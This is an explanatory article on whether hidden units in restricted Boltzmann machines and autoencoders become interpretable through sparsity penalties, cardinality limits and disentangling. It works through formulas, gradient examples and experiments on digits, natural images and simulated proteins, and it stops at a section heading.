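# Interpretability of hidden units in restricted Boltzmann machines and autoencoders: what sparsity and disentangling achieve

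## What would make a hidden unit interpretable?

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple computing elements called units. Those between the input and the output are hidden units, and usually nobody decides beforehand what they should represent. Training adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, until the network does its task well, and what each hidden unit responds to is a by-product. For each input, every hidden unit in the trained network produces a number, called its activation. One can reasonably ask whether any of these numbers means something on its own.

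Restricted Boltzmann machines and autoencoders are well suited to studying interpretability because both learn their hidden units from unlabelled data. Researchers have mainly tried to make those units interpretable by training for sparsity, where most units are inactive on most inputs, and for disentangling, where different units represent different properties of the data.

### Two models that learn without labels

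A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probability model with two layers. The visible units hold the data, for instance the black and white pixels of a small image, and the hidden units hold a learned description of it. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and no unit connects to another in its own layer (this is the restriction in the name). Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the standard form for units that are either 0 or 1. Each joint setting of the visible units v and hidden units h has an energy:

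E(v, h) = − Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, while the biases aᵢ and bⱼ set how readily each unit turns on without other input. The probability of a setting is proportional to e^(−E), so low energy means high probability. Two conditional distributions follow:

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Once the image is fixed, the hidden units of an RBM are independent of each other, so a computer can sample all of them in one step. Over the whole data set, they need not be independent. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019) point out in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that an RBM does not impose this kind of independence on its hidden units, unlike methods such as independent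 component analysis.

Summing over the hidden units gives the probability of an image as a product to which each hidden unit contributes the factor 1 + exp(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ). Several units therefore account for one image together. Montúfar (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, contrasts this with a mixture model, where each input comes from a single component. Twenty binary hidden units have about a million joint settings, while a mixture model with twenty components can sort inputs into twenty groups.

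To train an RBM, one wants to raise the probability of the training images. The exact rule compares, for each weight, how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when data drive the network and how often they are on together when the model runs freely. Collecting the second average takes a very long time. Contrastive divergence is a shortcut. One sets the visible units to a training image, samples the hidden units, samples a reconstruction of the image from them, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Each weight then changes by

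Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon)

where ε is a small step size and the brackets denote averages. A weight grows if its two units coincide more often under the data than under the model's own reconstructions. Hinton concedes that this only crudely approximates the true gradient, and adds that it works well enough in many applications.

An autoencoder gets to a similar place without needing a probability model. An encoder turns the input x into hidden activations, for example h = f(Wx + b) with f some simple nonlinear function. A decoder turns the activations back into an estimate of the input, for example x̂ = W′h + c. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖². With a hidden layer as wide as the input, the network could simply copy, so designers make the layer narrower or add a constraint such as sparsity. (In a variational autoencoder, or VAE,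 the hidden units are random variables that training holds close to a fixed distribution.)

Neither objective contains a term for interpretability. In a linear autoencoder, which has no function f, one can mix the hidden units by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the decoder without changing the reconstructions, even if every new unit is a blend of all the old ones. Similarly, Tubiana and colleagues show that when an RBM's hidden units are real-valued with a quadratic energy term, rotating the weights among the units leaves the probability of every input unchanged. They conclude that the weights of one such unit cannot be interpreted separately from the rest. Nonlinear units generally break this symmetry, but that alone does not guarantee identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions determine the units up to order and scale.

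### Ways of reading a unit

The obvious first step in interpreting a hidden unit that connects directly to pixels is to draw its weights in the layout of the image. Hinton recommends these pictures, known as receptive fields by analogy with neurons in the visual system, but warns against giving each unit its own brightness scale, which makes a unit with weak weights look as crisp as one with strong weights. Even a well-scaled picture shows only the pattern that would activate the unit most strongly, which may never occur in the data. In deeper layers, the weights connect to other hidden units, so they can't be drawn as an image in this way.

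Tubiana and colleagues offer unusually clear examples because they worked with simulated proteins whose rules they knew. Each protein is a chain of 27 amino acids that folds on a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. The researchers trained an RBM with 100 hidden units and a penalty on its weights, using 36,000 sequences that all fold into the same shape. One hidden unit's large weights were mostly at positions 3 and 26, which touch in the folded protein. These weights had opposite signs for positively and negatively charged amino acids. A reader can guess from this that the unit detects a pair of attracting charges.

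A second method is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most. It uses real data and works at any depth, but the strongest activations may not represent the rest of the unit's range. For example, the histogram of the protein unit's input over all sequences has three peaks. Sequences at one end have a positive charge at position 3 and a negative charge at position 26, those at the other end have the reverse, and those in the middle have like charges or none. Someone who collected only the strongest positive responses would report "positive at 3, negative at 26" and miss half of what the unit encodes. The whole histogram is better evidence and takes little more work to produce.

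If the data have labels, one can also correlate a unit's activation with a label, which gives a number without requiring human judgement. However, this method can only find labelled properties, and it cannot separate a property from others that occur with it. In the simulated proteins, positions 1 and 26 are far apart in the fold but often carry the same charge, because opposite charges would favour a competing fold in which the two positions are neighbours. A unit with weights only at position 1 would therefore still correlate with the charge at position 26.

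The remaining method is to fix the unit at a chosen value, or remove it, and see what changes in the output. Only this method tests what the unit does inside the model. Tubiana and colleagues fixed one hidden unit of their protein RBM and sampled new sequences. The sign of the fixed value determined the pattern of charges at five positions, and the generated sequences still folded correctly with high probability, although they differed from the nearest training sequence at about 40% of positions. This is good evidence that the unit controls the charges, but showing that it controls nothing else would require measuring every other property of the sequences. Removing a unit may also have little visible effect if another unit does the same thing.

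### Four claims about a unit

People who call a unit interpretable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. An autoencoder for photographs of faces might, for instance, have a unit that is strongly active on smiling faces.

The weakest claim is that the unit is selective, meaning that it responds to some inputs much more than to others. This can be checked from the activations alone. A stronger claim is that a person can name what the unit responds to. Because this is partly a claim about people, the proper test is to give people the name, or some example inputs, and see whether they can predict the unit's response to new inputs. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, using a psychophysical experiment (one on human perception) to compare single neurons with features from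 other decompositions of the same network.

A stronger claim is that the unit carries only one factor of variation, meaning a property that varies across the data, such as whether a face smiles or where an object is. The smile unit might also rise a little whenever the head tilts. Viewers would still name it "smile", which would correctly describe its strongest responses. The last claim is that changing the unit changes only that factor. Raising the unit might make the decoder produce both a smile and lighter hair, because the two went together in the training photographs.

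A unit can also carry a single factor without being very selective. For example, a unit whose activation follows the horizontal position of an object is active on practically every image, but it may carry only position. The five-position protein unit is harder to classify. Its weights cover a triangle of charges at positions 20, 1 and 18 and a separate pair at 3 and 26. These would probably look like two unrelated factors to anyone who didn't know about the competing fold, which is what makes sense of them as a single constraint. The number of factors a unit carries therefore depends on what one counts as a factor.

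A representation is sparse if its units are active selectively. Under population sparsity, a given input activates few units, and under lifetime sparsity, a given unit is active on few inputs. Disentangling concerns what the units represent. In a disentangled representation, one or a few units carry each factor of variation and little else. Sparsity by definition guarantees only selective activity, so a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things such as legal text and DNA sequences, can still be rarely active. Hinton does say that rarely active hidden units are typically easier to interpret than units active half the time, but he offers this as practical experience.

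Not every unit in an ordinary network is polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons in the multilayer perceptron (fully connected) blocks of language models form as sparse a set of features as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break such neurons into cleaner parts. This result is a reason not to assume that raw units are uninterpretable, although a sparse feature isn't necessarily one we can name.

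### Prototypical, intricate and compositional representations

Whether a unit is interpretable also depends on how the layer divides the representation among its units. Tubiana and colleagues describe three possibilities. A handwritten 7 that slants to the right and has a bar through its stem can illustrate all three.

In a prototypical representation, about one hidden unit is strongly active and the rest are nearly inactive. The slanted, barred 7 activates a unit whose weights look like a slanted, barred 7. Other units represent an upright 7, a round 0, and so on, much like clusters. Such units are sparse and very easy to name, but they do not separate factors. A single unit encodes the digit's identity, slant and bar together, so the hidden layer represents a slanted 4 and a slanted 7 as if they had nothing in common.

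In an intricate representation, the same image activates all the units at weak or moderate levels. An upright 7 produces slightly different levels. Together, the units may be very informative about the image, and a classifier could use them well, but the weights of a single unit have no simple interpretation.

A compositional representation activates several units, but only a small fraction of the layer. For the 7, these might be one unit for the horizontal stroke at the top, one for the slanting stem and one for the bar. The unit for the top stroke could also be active for a 5. Each unit's weights describe a part, and different combinations of parts yield different images. Tubiana and colleagues favour this kind of representation because it captures what very different inputs share, and because someone who has interpreted the units can generate inputs with chosen features by switching on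 the corresponding units.

Prototypical and compositional representations are both sparse, so a low count of active units is not enough to tell which one a model has learned. A compositional representation also need not be disentangled. For example, a layer might have separate units for slanting stems and slanting bars, which are parts, but no unit for slant, which is a factor.

### Why sparsity or independence should help

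The expectation that such units would be useful comes from theories of the brain. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory relays recode incoming signals to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. Sights and sounds are highly redundant. Neighbouring points in a scene, for example, tend to look alike, and an efficient code would exploit such regularities. Barlow included the average number of nerve impulses among the limits on capacity, which suggests a code in which most neurons are usually inactive.

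Barlow (1989) argued in *Unsupervised Learning* that independence is also desirable, because it lets an animal form associations with logical combinations of a representation's elements as well as with single elements. When two elements are independent, the frequency of their occurring together is the product of their separate frequencies.

Barlow later decided that he had put too much emphasis on compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he points out that the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, which does not look like compression. He also argues that a compressed code would be bad for learning. Such a code typically keeps many neurons active at once, and no neuron is active when, and only when, a particular thing of interest is present, so the brain has nowhere to count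 how often that thing occurs. Ten binary units can distinguish a thousand states, but counting those states reliably takes about a thousand units in the simpler of two models he cites. He concludes that the code should keep the number of active neurons small, though the total number may be large.

Barlow was thinking of an animal, but a researcher inspecting a hidden layer has much the same problem. When an element is active for only one thing, it is easy to count how often that thing occurs and to tell what the element represents.

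In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this line of thought into a working algorithm. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns, I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y), where φᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ its activation. Training minimised a cost with two parts:

cost = Σ (image − reconstruction)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

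In this formula, σ is a scaling constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. The penalty function S gives a larger total when activity is spread over many coefficients than when the same activity is concentrated in a few. With S(x) = |x|, one of the versions they tried, and σ = 1, the values of S sum to 1 for the activations (1, 0) and to about 1.42 for (0.71, 0.71), a vector of the same length. The model has no encoder, so for each patch the computer searches for the activations that minimize the formula, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

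Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from a few known components, and the learned patterns matched those components, even where they overlapped. They then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The large majority of patterns became short stripes, each with one position, orientation and scale. Neurons called simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond best to similar stimuli. Principal component analysis, which only requires components to be uncorrelated, gave patterns that extended over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also presented single spots at every position, recorded each unit's activation, and compared these responses with the learned patterns. The responses closely matched the patterns, but the units were more selective than their patterns suggested, because the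 sparsity cost discourages several patterns from representing the same piece of image.

Training produced units that people could name, although the cost function has no term for edges or names. By the criteria above, the result supports selectivity and naming, and for the artificial images it also supports a match with the true components. Olshausen and Field also wanted the units to be independent, and they used sparsity to pursue this. The joint entropy of a set of variables (their total unpredictability) equals the sum of the individual entropies if the variables are independent and is smaller otherwise. If a code preserves the information in the image, lowering the individual entropies must therefore remove some of the dependence. Training lowered the entropy of the activations from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, which suggests that the units became less dependent but does not show that they were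 independent.

The approach also relied on the conjecture that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any given natural image. This is plausible for edges, because any particular edge is absent from most patches. It is much less plausible for lighting or object size, which have some value in every image, and it is not obvious why penalizing activity would make one unit track lighting alone.

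## How does a penalty on average activation make a layer sparse?

An ordinary RBM tends to spread its description of an input over many hidden units, because nothing in its training rule keeps units off. In 2007 Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, added a term that penalizes a unit when its average activation departs from a low target. Their hidden units are binary, so a unit's activation on one input is the probability that it is on, and qⱼ is the average of that probability over all the training examples. Training minimizes

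− Σₗ log P(v⁽ˡ⁾) + λ Σⱼ (p − qⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the model gives more probability to the training examples v⁽ˡ⁾. In the second, p is the target and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lee and colleagues stacked two such RBMs. The first learned edge detectors from patches of natural photographs. They used p = 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second, with λ = 1/p, and reported that the results depended very little on λ.

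### The algorithm and its shortcut

Each round of training consists of an ordinary contrastive divergence update followed by a step of gradient descent on the penalty. If y is the unit's activation on one input, the slope of the function σ at that point is y(1 − y), so (leaving out constant factors) the penalty step changes the unit's bias by

Δbⱼ ∝ −2λ(qⱼ − p) × average of y(1 − y)

The penalty lowers the bias of a unit that is on too often, which makes the unit less active on every input, and raises the bias of a unit that is on too rarely.

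The penalty also has a gradient for the weights, but Lee and colleagues did not update the weights in this step. The average qⱼ runs over the whole training set, while their program used only 200 image patches at a time, and a small batch gives a biased estimate of the gradient because the penalty is squared. Over many random batches, the mean of (p − q_batch)² is (p − q)² plus the variance of q_batch, so the estimate also penalizes fluctuation from batch to batch.

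The size of this extra term depends on the kind of unit. A unit that is fully on for 5% of patches and off for the rest has exactly the right average for p = 0.05, but its average over a batch of 200 varies with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so it keeps incurring a small penalty. A unit that stays at 0.05 on every patch incurs none. The error therefore slightly disfavors selective units, which are the kind one wants. Changing only the biases confines the error to the unit's overall level of activity and keeps it from reshaping the weights, but does not remove it.

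When the penalty is applied only to the biases, it can work against contrastive divergence. The penalty keeps lowering a unit's bias to make it activate less often, while contrastive divergence keeps raising its weights to make it useful. An alternative is to apply the penalty to both the weights and the biases, using a running average of q over many batches, which fluctuates much less.

### Cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler forms

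The squared difference is only one way to measure the gap between q and p. Swersky, Tarlow and colleagues, in *Cardinality Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2012), train their sparse RBM for comparison with a cross-entropy penalty, which for one unit is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Subtracting the smallest value this expression can take, which depends only on p, gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

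KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q = p and grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Since the two forms differ by a constant, they have the same gradient and train the network identically. A sparse autoencoder trained on raw data, such as image patches, can use the same penalty if its hidden activations stay between 0 and 1. The penalty adds β Σⱼ KL(p‖qⱼ) to the reconstruction error, where β has the same role as λ. Computing the exact gradient requires first running the encoder over the whole training set, because each example's correction depends on q.

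The choice between the squared and the cross-entropy penalty affects how strongly training pushes a unit toward its target activation. Suppose the target p is 0.05 and a unit's activation q is 0.2 on every input. The derivative of the squared penalty with respect to the unit's total input is 2 × (0.2 − 0.05) × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048. The derivative of the cross-entropy penalty with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Multiplying it by the sigmoid's slope, q(1 − q), gives the derivative with respect to the total input, which is q − p, or 0.15. The table repeats the calculation for other constant activations, with the strength of both penalties set to 1. A positive value means training lowers the unit's input.

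| Activation on every input | Squared penalty | Cross-entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0001 | −0.049 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.94 |

At an average activation of 0.2, the cross-entropy gradient is about three times as large as the squared penalty's, a difference that a larger λ on the squared penalty could make up. (With λ = 1/p = 20, the squared penalty's gradient is 0.96.) No single λ can make up the differences in the other rows. The squared penalty pushes a unit stuck near 1 more weakly than a unit at 0.2, and it gives a nearly dead unit practically no push. The cross-entropy penalty pushes the nearly dead unit about 500 times as strongly, which revives it.

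The result q − p is exact only for a unit with the same activation on every input. In general, it must be multiplied by the ratio of the average of y(1 − y) to q(1 − q), which shrinks as the unit's activations move closer to 0 or 1. If a unit is fully on for 20 inputs in 100 and fully off for the others, the exact gradient of either penalty is zero, although q is four times the target. Swersky and colleagues treat the derivative as proportional to q − p on every input, and that rule still pushes the unit's activation down.

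### What the target leaves open

Units with very different activation patterns can have the same low average. One unit might have an activation of 0.05 on each of 100 inputs, while another has an activation of 1 on five of them and 0 on the other 95. Both have q = 0.05 and incur no penalty, but only the second is selective. Goh, Thome and Cord raise this objection in *Biasing Restricted Boltzmann Machines to Manipulate Latent Selectivity and Sparsity* (2010). They distinguish the two cases with an activity ratio, the square of the mean activation divided by the mean of the squared activations. It equals 1 for the constant unit and 0.05 for the selective one.

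Units can be nearly constant at the start of training. A common initialization sets the weights near zero and every hidden bias to log(p/(1 − p)), which is about −2.94 for p = 0.05. Each unit then has an activation of about 0.05 on every input, so the layer meets its target before it has learned anything.

The penalty makes units selective in combination with the rest of the objective. A unit with constant activation doesn't help distinguish one image from another, so it contributes little to the likelihood. The penalty limits a unit's total activity, and maximising the likelihood tends to concentrate that activity on inputs where the unit helps to explain the pixels. Goh and colleagues point out that when a selective unit's average activation is somewhat above its target, the usual update can still make the unit less selective, because it lowers the high activations along with the low ones.

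A penalty on each unit's average activation also doesn't guarantee population sparsity, in which each input activates only a few units. If each of 1,000 units has an average activation of 0.05, total activation averages 50 per input, but the total can vary between inputs. Five inputs in 100 could fully activate all 1,000 units while the other 95 activate none, and every unit would still meet its target.

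Goh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of ten units and ten inputs. Each unit is on for exactly two inputs, but always two of the same three, so those three inputs activate six or seven units each and the other seven activate none. In a second grid, every input activates exactly two units, but always from the same three, so the other seven units are never on. Lifetime sparsity and population sparsity therefore do not ensure each other.

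Swersky and colleagues trained an RBM with the cross-entropy penalty on black-and-white images of polygons, some nearly empty and some almost filled. They tuned the penalty strength until the average image activated 10% of the hidden units, but some images still activated more than half of them. On handwritten digits, where the number of lit pixels varies much less, they saw no such difference between an RBM with this penalty and one with an exact limit on active units.

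Too strong a penalty can leave inputs with no active units. Osendorfer, Bayer and colleagues (2013) observed this in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors*, using 512 hidden units and a target average activation of 0.05. Their task was to match patches from different photographs that show the same spot on a landmark. For the Statue of Liberty, the penalty cut the rate of incorrect matches from 47.6% to 37.9%, measured at a threshold that finds 95% of the true matches. But the results were very sensitive to the penalty's strength, and when they set it too high, some patches activated no units and the matching got drastically worse.

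The target also doesn't constrain what a unit represents. Shuffling a unit's activations among the inputs leaves q, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. Any pressure for the inputs that activate a unit to have something in common has to come from the likelihood or the reconstruction error.

### Setting a target for every input

Goh and colleagues replace the single number p with a separate target for each unit on each input. They rank a unit's activations across the training examples, rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and set

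target = rank^(1/μ − 1)

where μ is the desired average. For μ = 0.05 the exponent is 19. The input that activates the unit most gets a target of 1, an input that ranks above 95% of the others gets 0.38, and one in the middle gets about 0.000002. The rule keeps the order of the unit's preferences and exaggerates it, so the strongest responses move up while nearly everything else moves down. In the half of contrastive divergence driven by data, a mixture of the actual activation and this target then takes the place of the activation.

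Applying the same formula across the units for one input produces population sparsity. Goh and colleagues apply it first across units and then across inputs. When they trained on handwritten digits with targets across inputs alone, some digits activated far more units than others. When they used targets across units alone, some units were almost always on or almost always off. These targets act only during training, so they influence what the network learns but do not guarantee how it responds to a new image.

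Luo, Shen and Niu (2010), in *Sparse Group Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, do without targets. They divide the hidden units into small groups and, for each input, penalize the sum over groups of

N = √(Σ y²)

where the sum inside the root runs over the activations in one group. With respect to a unit's total input, the derivative of this penalty is y²(1 − y)/N. Suppose that two units in a group have activations of 0.9 and 0.5 and the others are off. The derivative is then about 0.08 for the stronger unit and 0.12 for the weaker one, so the weaker one gets the larger push down. If the unit at 0.5 is the only active member of its group, its derivative rises to 0.25. The penalty therefore tends to switch off groups that are only moderately active, and within an active group it tends to leave a few strong units.

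Luo and colleagues compared the sparsity of RBMs with 600 hidden units on handwritten digits, using a scale where 0 means all units are equally active and 1 means only one unit is active. The ordinary RBM averaged 0.50 per image, compared with 0.68 when units were penalized in groups of three and 0.65 in groups of five. The grouped models also gave unseen digits a higher estimated probability. In their experience, groups have to stay below about ten units, because in a large group the other active units weaken the penalty's effect on each unit. Raising λ to compensate can stop units from learning an input.

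Halkias, Paris and Glotin (2013), in *Sparse Penalty in Deep Belief Networks*, later tested the same kind of penalty in deeper networks on three collections of digits, with less encouraging results. With groups of 20, many activations moved towards zero, but a large proportion settled at high values, which they suggest may be due to the choice and size of the groups. Separate groups gave classification accuracy about equal to that of the ordinary network or slightly lower, and overlapping groups lowered it further, in the worst case from 94.85% to 80.90%. Classification scores are weak evidence of whether the units were readable, but these results suggest that the gains Luo and colleagues saw depend on the details of the setup.

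### Limiting the number of active units

The cardinality RBM of Swersky and colleagues builds a limit on the number of active hidden units into the probability model. It multiplies the RBM's probability for each joint setting of the visible and hidden units by 1 if at most k hidden units are on and by 0 otherwise. No sampled hidden state can then have more than k units on, for training images or for new ones. Every polygon image activated 10% of the hidden layer, the maximum allowed, whereas some inputs had activated over half the layer in the penalized RBM.

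With a limit of k active hidden units, the units are no longer independent given the image, since each one that turns on leaves room for fewer others. There are too many permitted combinations to try them all, so the algorithm goes through the units in order and computes the probability of each possible running count of active units. It then samples the units by working backwards from the final count. The computation grows with the number of units times k. If exactly one unit must be on, the model becomes a mixture model, which represents each input with a single prototype.

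Swersky and colleagues also trained RBMs with 50 hidden units on 1,740 papers from a machine learning conference, and described each unit by its five most strongly connected words. For computer vision, the best-matching unit of the ordinary RBM had "images, pixel, computer, quickly, stanford", while that of the cardinality RBM had "image, images, pixels, objects, recognition". The RBM with the cross-entropy penalty did about as well as the cardinality RBM. Since these units were the best matches among all the units of each model, the comparison illustrates what units can look like but does not measure how many are like that.

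Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, impose a similar limit with a much simpler method. Their autoencoder takes a raw image, computes z = Wᵀx + b, keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs the image as Wz + b′. With k = 2, for example, activations of (3.1, 0.4, 2.2, 1.9) become (3.1, 0, 2.2, 0). Backpropagation passes the error only through the units that were kept. The method uses no target activation or sparsity penalty, and apart from the selection the network is linear. The limit holds for every input, though when Makhzani and Frey use the activations for classification they often keep somewhat more than k. Researchers now use the same selection rule in sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of language models.

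Strict limits tend to produce dead units, which are never active. In a k-sparse autoencoder with k = 15, a few units are selected early in training, and only these are updated, which makes them more likely to be selected again. They behave like cluster centres, each corresponding to a group of training images. Makhzani and Frey avoid dead units by starting with k = 100, so that every unit gets some training, and lowering k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

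When Swersky and colleagues trained the cardinality RBM from random weights, a small set of units also learned broad features and kept the others from being used. To remedy this, they added back the cross-entropy penalty. The hard limit already keeps the number of active units down, so the penalty now serves the opposite purpose, making sure every unit gets used.

### Choosing the level of sparsity

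Typical targets for a unit's average activation lie between 0.01 and 0.1. Goh and colleagues trained RBMs with 1,000 hidden units on handwritten digits, varying the target μ from 0.001 to 0.12, and measured how evenly each unit's activity was spread over the ten digits. Lower targets always concentrated a unit's activity on fewer digits. Targets between about 0.01 and 0.1 gave better classification than an ordinary RBM, with 29% fewer errors at the best setting. Below that range, classification got worse even though activity was concentrated on fewer digits, because the units responded to individual training images and no longer generalized.

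The number k has a comparable effect. On handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey found very local features with k = 100 and longer strokes with k = 40. With k = 10 the features became too global, as one would expect when a few units have to represent a whole digit. A very strict limit thus pushes the layer towards learning prototypes rather than reusable parts.

Training can also set the strength of the sparsity. Yasuda and Sekimoto (2024), in *Gaussian-discrete restricted Boltzmann machine with sparse-regularized hidden layer*, note that earlier sparse RBMs require choosing this strength by hand. They add a term to the energy function that makes nonzero hidden values less probable, and learn its size for each unit along with the weights. For a unit that can only be 0 or 1, such a term would amount to a lower bias. Their units can also take negative values, so the term favours zero over both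 positive and negative values. Their aim was to prevent overfitting, and they tested the method on artificial data without examining whether the units were easier to interpret.

Using a single target for the whole layer can also make units harder to interpret. Features of real data are not equally common, but the penalty pulls every unit towards the same average activation. Sevens make up about a tenth of a set of digits, so a unit that is fully on for every seven has about twice the average activation that a target of 0.05 allows. Training will push it to respond more weakly or to only some sevens, perhaps the slanted ones. A unit that responded only to a feature found in one image in a thousand would fall far below the target, and the easiest way to raise its average is to make it respond to something else as well. A strong enough penalty can therefore make some units polysemantic, even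 though it is meant to make them selective.

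## Do sparsely active units learn features that people recognise?

Lee and colleagues trained their sparse RBM on handwritten digits from MNIST and on natural photographs. For the digits, they first reduced each image to its 69 main principal components and gave the RBM 200 hidden units. When they drew each unit's weights as an image, many roughly resembled the pen strokes that make up digits. They did not score the resemblance or report results for an ordinary RBM trained on the same digits, which might have learned strokes without a sparsity penalty. Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025), in *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, point out that Hinton had already reported fragments of pen strokes in the hidden units of an RBM in 2002.

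For the photographs, Lee and colleagues trained 400 hidden units on 100,000 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The weights formed short, oriented edges, much like the patterns Olshausen and Field had obtained by penalizing activity. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues add that other people's ordinary RBMs had mostly learned diffuse patterns on such data, but that they had sometimes got an ordinary RBM to learn edges after long training with the right parameter settings. So the penalty seems to make edges much easier to obtain, though it isn't strictly necessary.

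### Corners in the second layer

The more informative result comes from a second RBM with 200 hidden units, trained on the activations of the first. After training, most of its weights were close to zero, and each unit had a few strong connections. A unit with strong positive weights to two edge detectors responds to a longer contour if the edges are in line, or to a corner if they meet at an angle.

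To test this, Lee and colleagues used a procedure from neuroscience. Ito and Komatsu had shown monkeys angles made of two line segments while recording from neurons in V2, the area of the visual cortex that comes after the primary visual area, V1. Lee's team showed the same angles to their network, moved each angle across the patch to find where a unit responded most, and noted which angle produced its peak response. The peak fell between 60 and 120 degrees for 17% of the second-layer units in the sparse network, compared with 22% in the monkey recordings and 2% in an ordinary RBM. The ordinary RBM's second layer had few corner units even when its first layer had learned edges.

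This is better evidence than a gallery of weights, since the angles were fixed in advance and the comparison has a control. It is also quite a small result. Seventeen per cent of 200 units is at most 34 units, and probably fewer, because the researchers first dropped units that responded most to random blurry patterns. (They did so because Ito and Komatsu had also left out neurons that responded poorly to angles and lines.)

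A peak response to a right angle doesn't make a unit a corner detector, either. Ito and Komatsu found many neurons that responded to almost any angle containing one particular line. Such a neuron still has a peak angle, but "line at 45 degrees" describes it better than "corner". The modelling study therefore also measured how far each unit tolerated changes to one line, to the width of the angle and to its orientation, and reports a fairly good match with the monkey data on many of these measures. The match is between two distributions, though, so a layer can have the same spread of preferred angles as V2 even if many of its units don't respond to a feature that people would recognise.

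A further check used bars, arcs and stars made of three lines meeting at a point. Many units responded mainly to one kind of shape. More units responded most strongly to acute angles than to obtuse ones, and few responded most strongly to stars. This pattern agrees with a separate set of V2 recordings.

### From edges to object parts

A fully connected RBM has to learn a separate copy of every feature for every position, which is impractical for large images. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, let all positions share the same small set of weights. A group of hidden units then applies one filter across the whole image. The network also divides each group into small blocks, for instance of 2 × 2 units, and allows at most one unit per block to be on. If Iₖ is the total input to unit k,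 the probability that it is on is

P(hₖ = 1) = exp(Iₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(I))

where the sum runs over the units in its block. The 1 in the denominator stands for the outcome in which all of them are off. A pooling unit above the block is on whenever one of the four is on, so it ignores small shifts in position.

The block rule is already a form of sparsity, because it keeps at least three quarters of the units off. The researchers also added the penalty on average activation. A later account, *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2011), gives the targets as 0.003 for the first layer and 0.005 for the second, roughly a tenth of those in the 2007 network.

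On natural scenes, the first layer learned oriented edges, and many second-layer units responded to contours, corners and surface boundaries. When the researchers removed the penalty, the first layer no longer learned oriented edges. This is a stronger claim than the 2007 footnote about ordinary RBMs, and the size of the layer may explain the difference. The layer has 24 groups of hidden units, each about as large as the image, so it has roughly 24 times as many hidden units as the image has pixels. Lee and colleagues warn that units in such a layer can end up detecting single pixels. The 2007 network had 400 units for 196 pixels, only about twice as many, which makes such trivial solutions less likely.

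They then trained two further layers on unlabelled photographs from one category at a time, such as faces or cars. The second layer's filters looked like parts of the objects, and the third layer's like larger combinations of parts. To put a number on this, they measured how well a single feature separates the category from two others. The measure is the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the images a feature picks out that really belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category that it picks out. A perfect feature scores 1, and a feature unrelated to the category scores about a third if the three categories are equally common. The averages were:

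| Training images for layers 2 and 3 | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The rise is large, but the choice of training images accounts for some of it. The upper layers of the face network were trained only on faces, so there was no reason for their features to fit a car. The score also doesn't distinguish a nose detector from a unit that responds to faces in a way nobody could name. A second experiment avoids the first problem. The researchers trained a network on a mixture of unlabelled images of cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes, and measured how much uncertainty about the category remains when a feature is strongly active. The uncertainty fell from layer to layer, although the network was trained without any information about the four categories. Some second-layer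 parts were specific to one category and others were shared by several, as one would expect of a compositional representation.

None of the object-part experiments includes a network without the sparsity penalty, so they can't separate the effect of sparsity from those of depth, shared weights and pooling, which also changed.

### Invariance and the face unit

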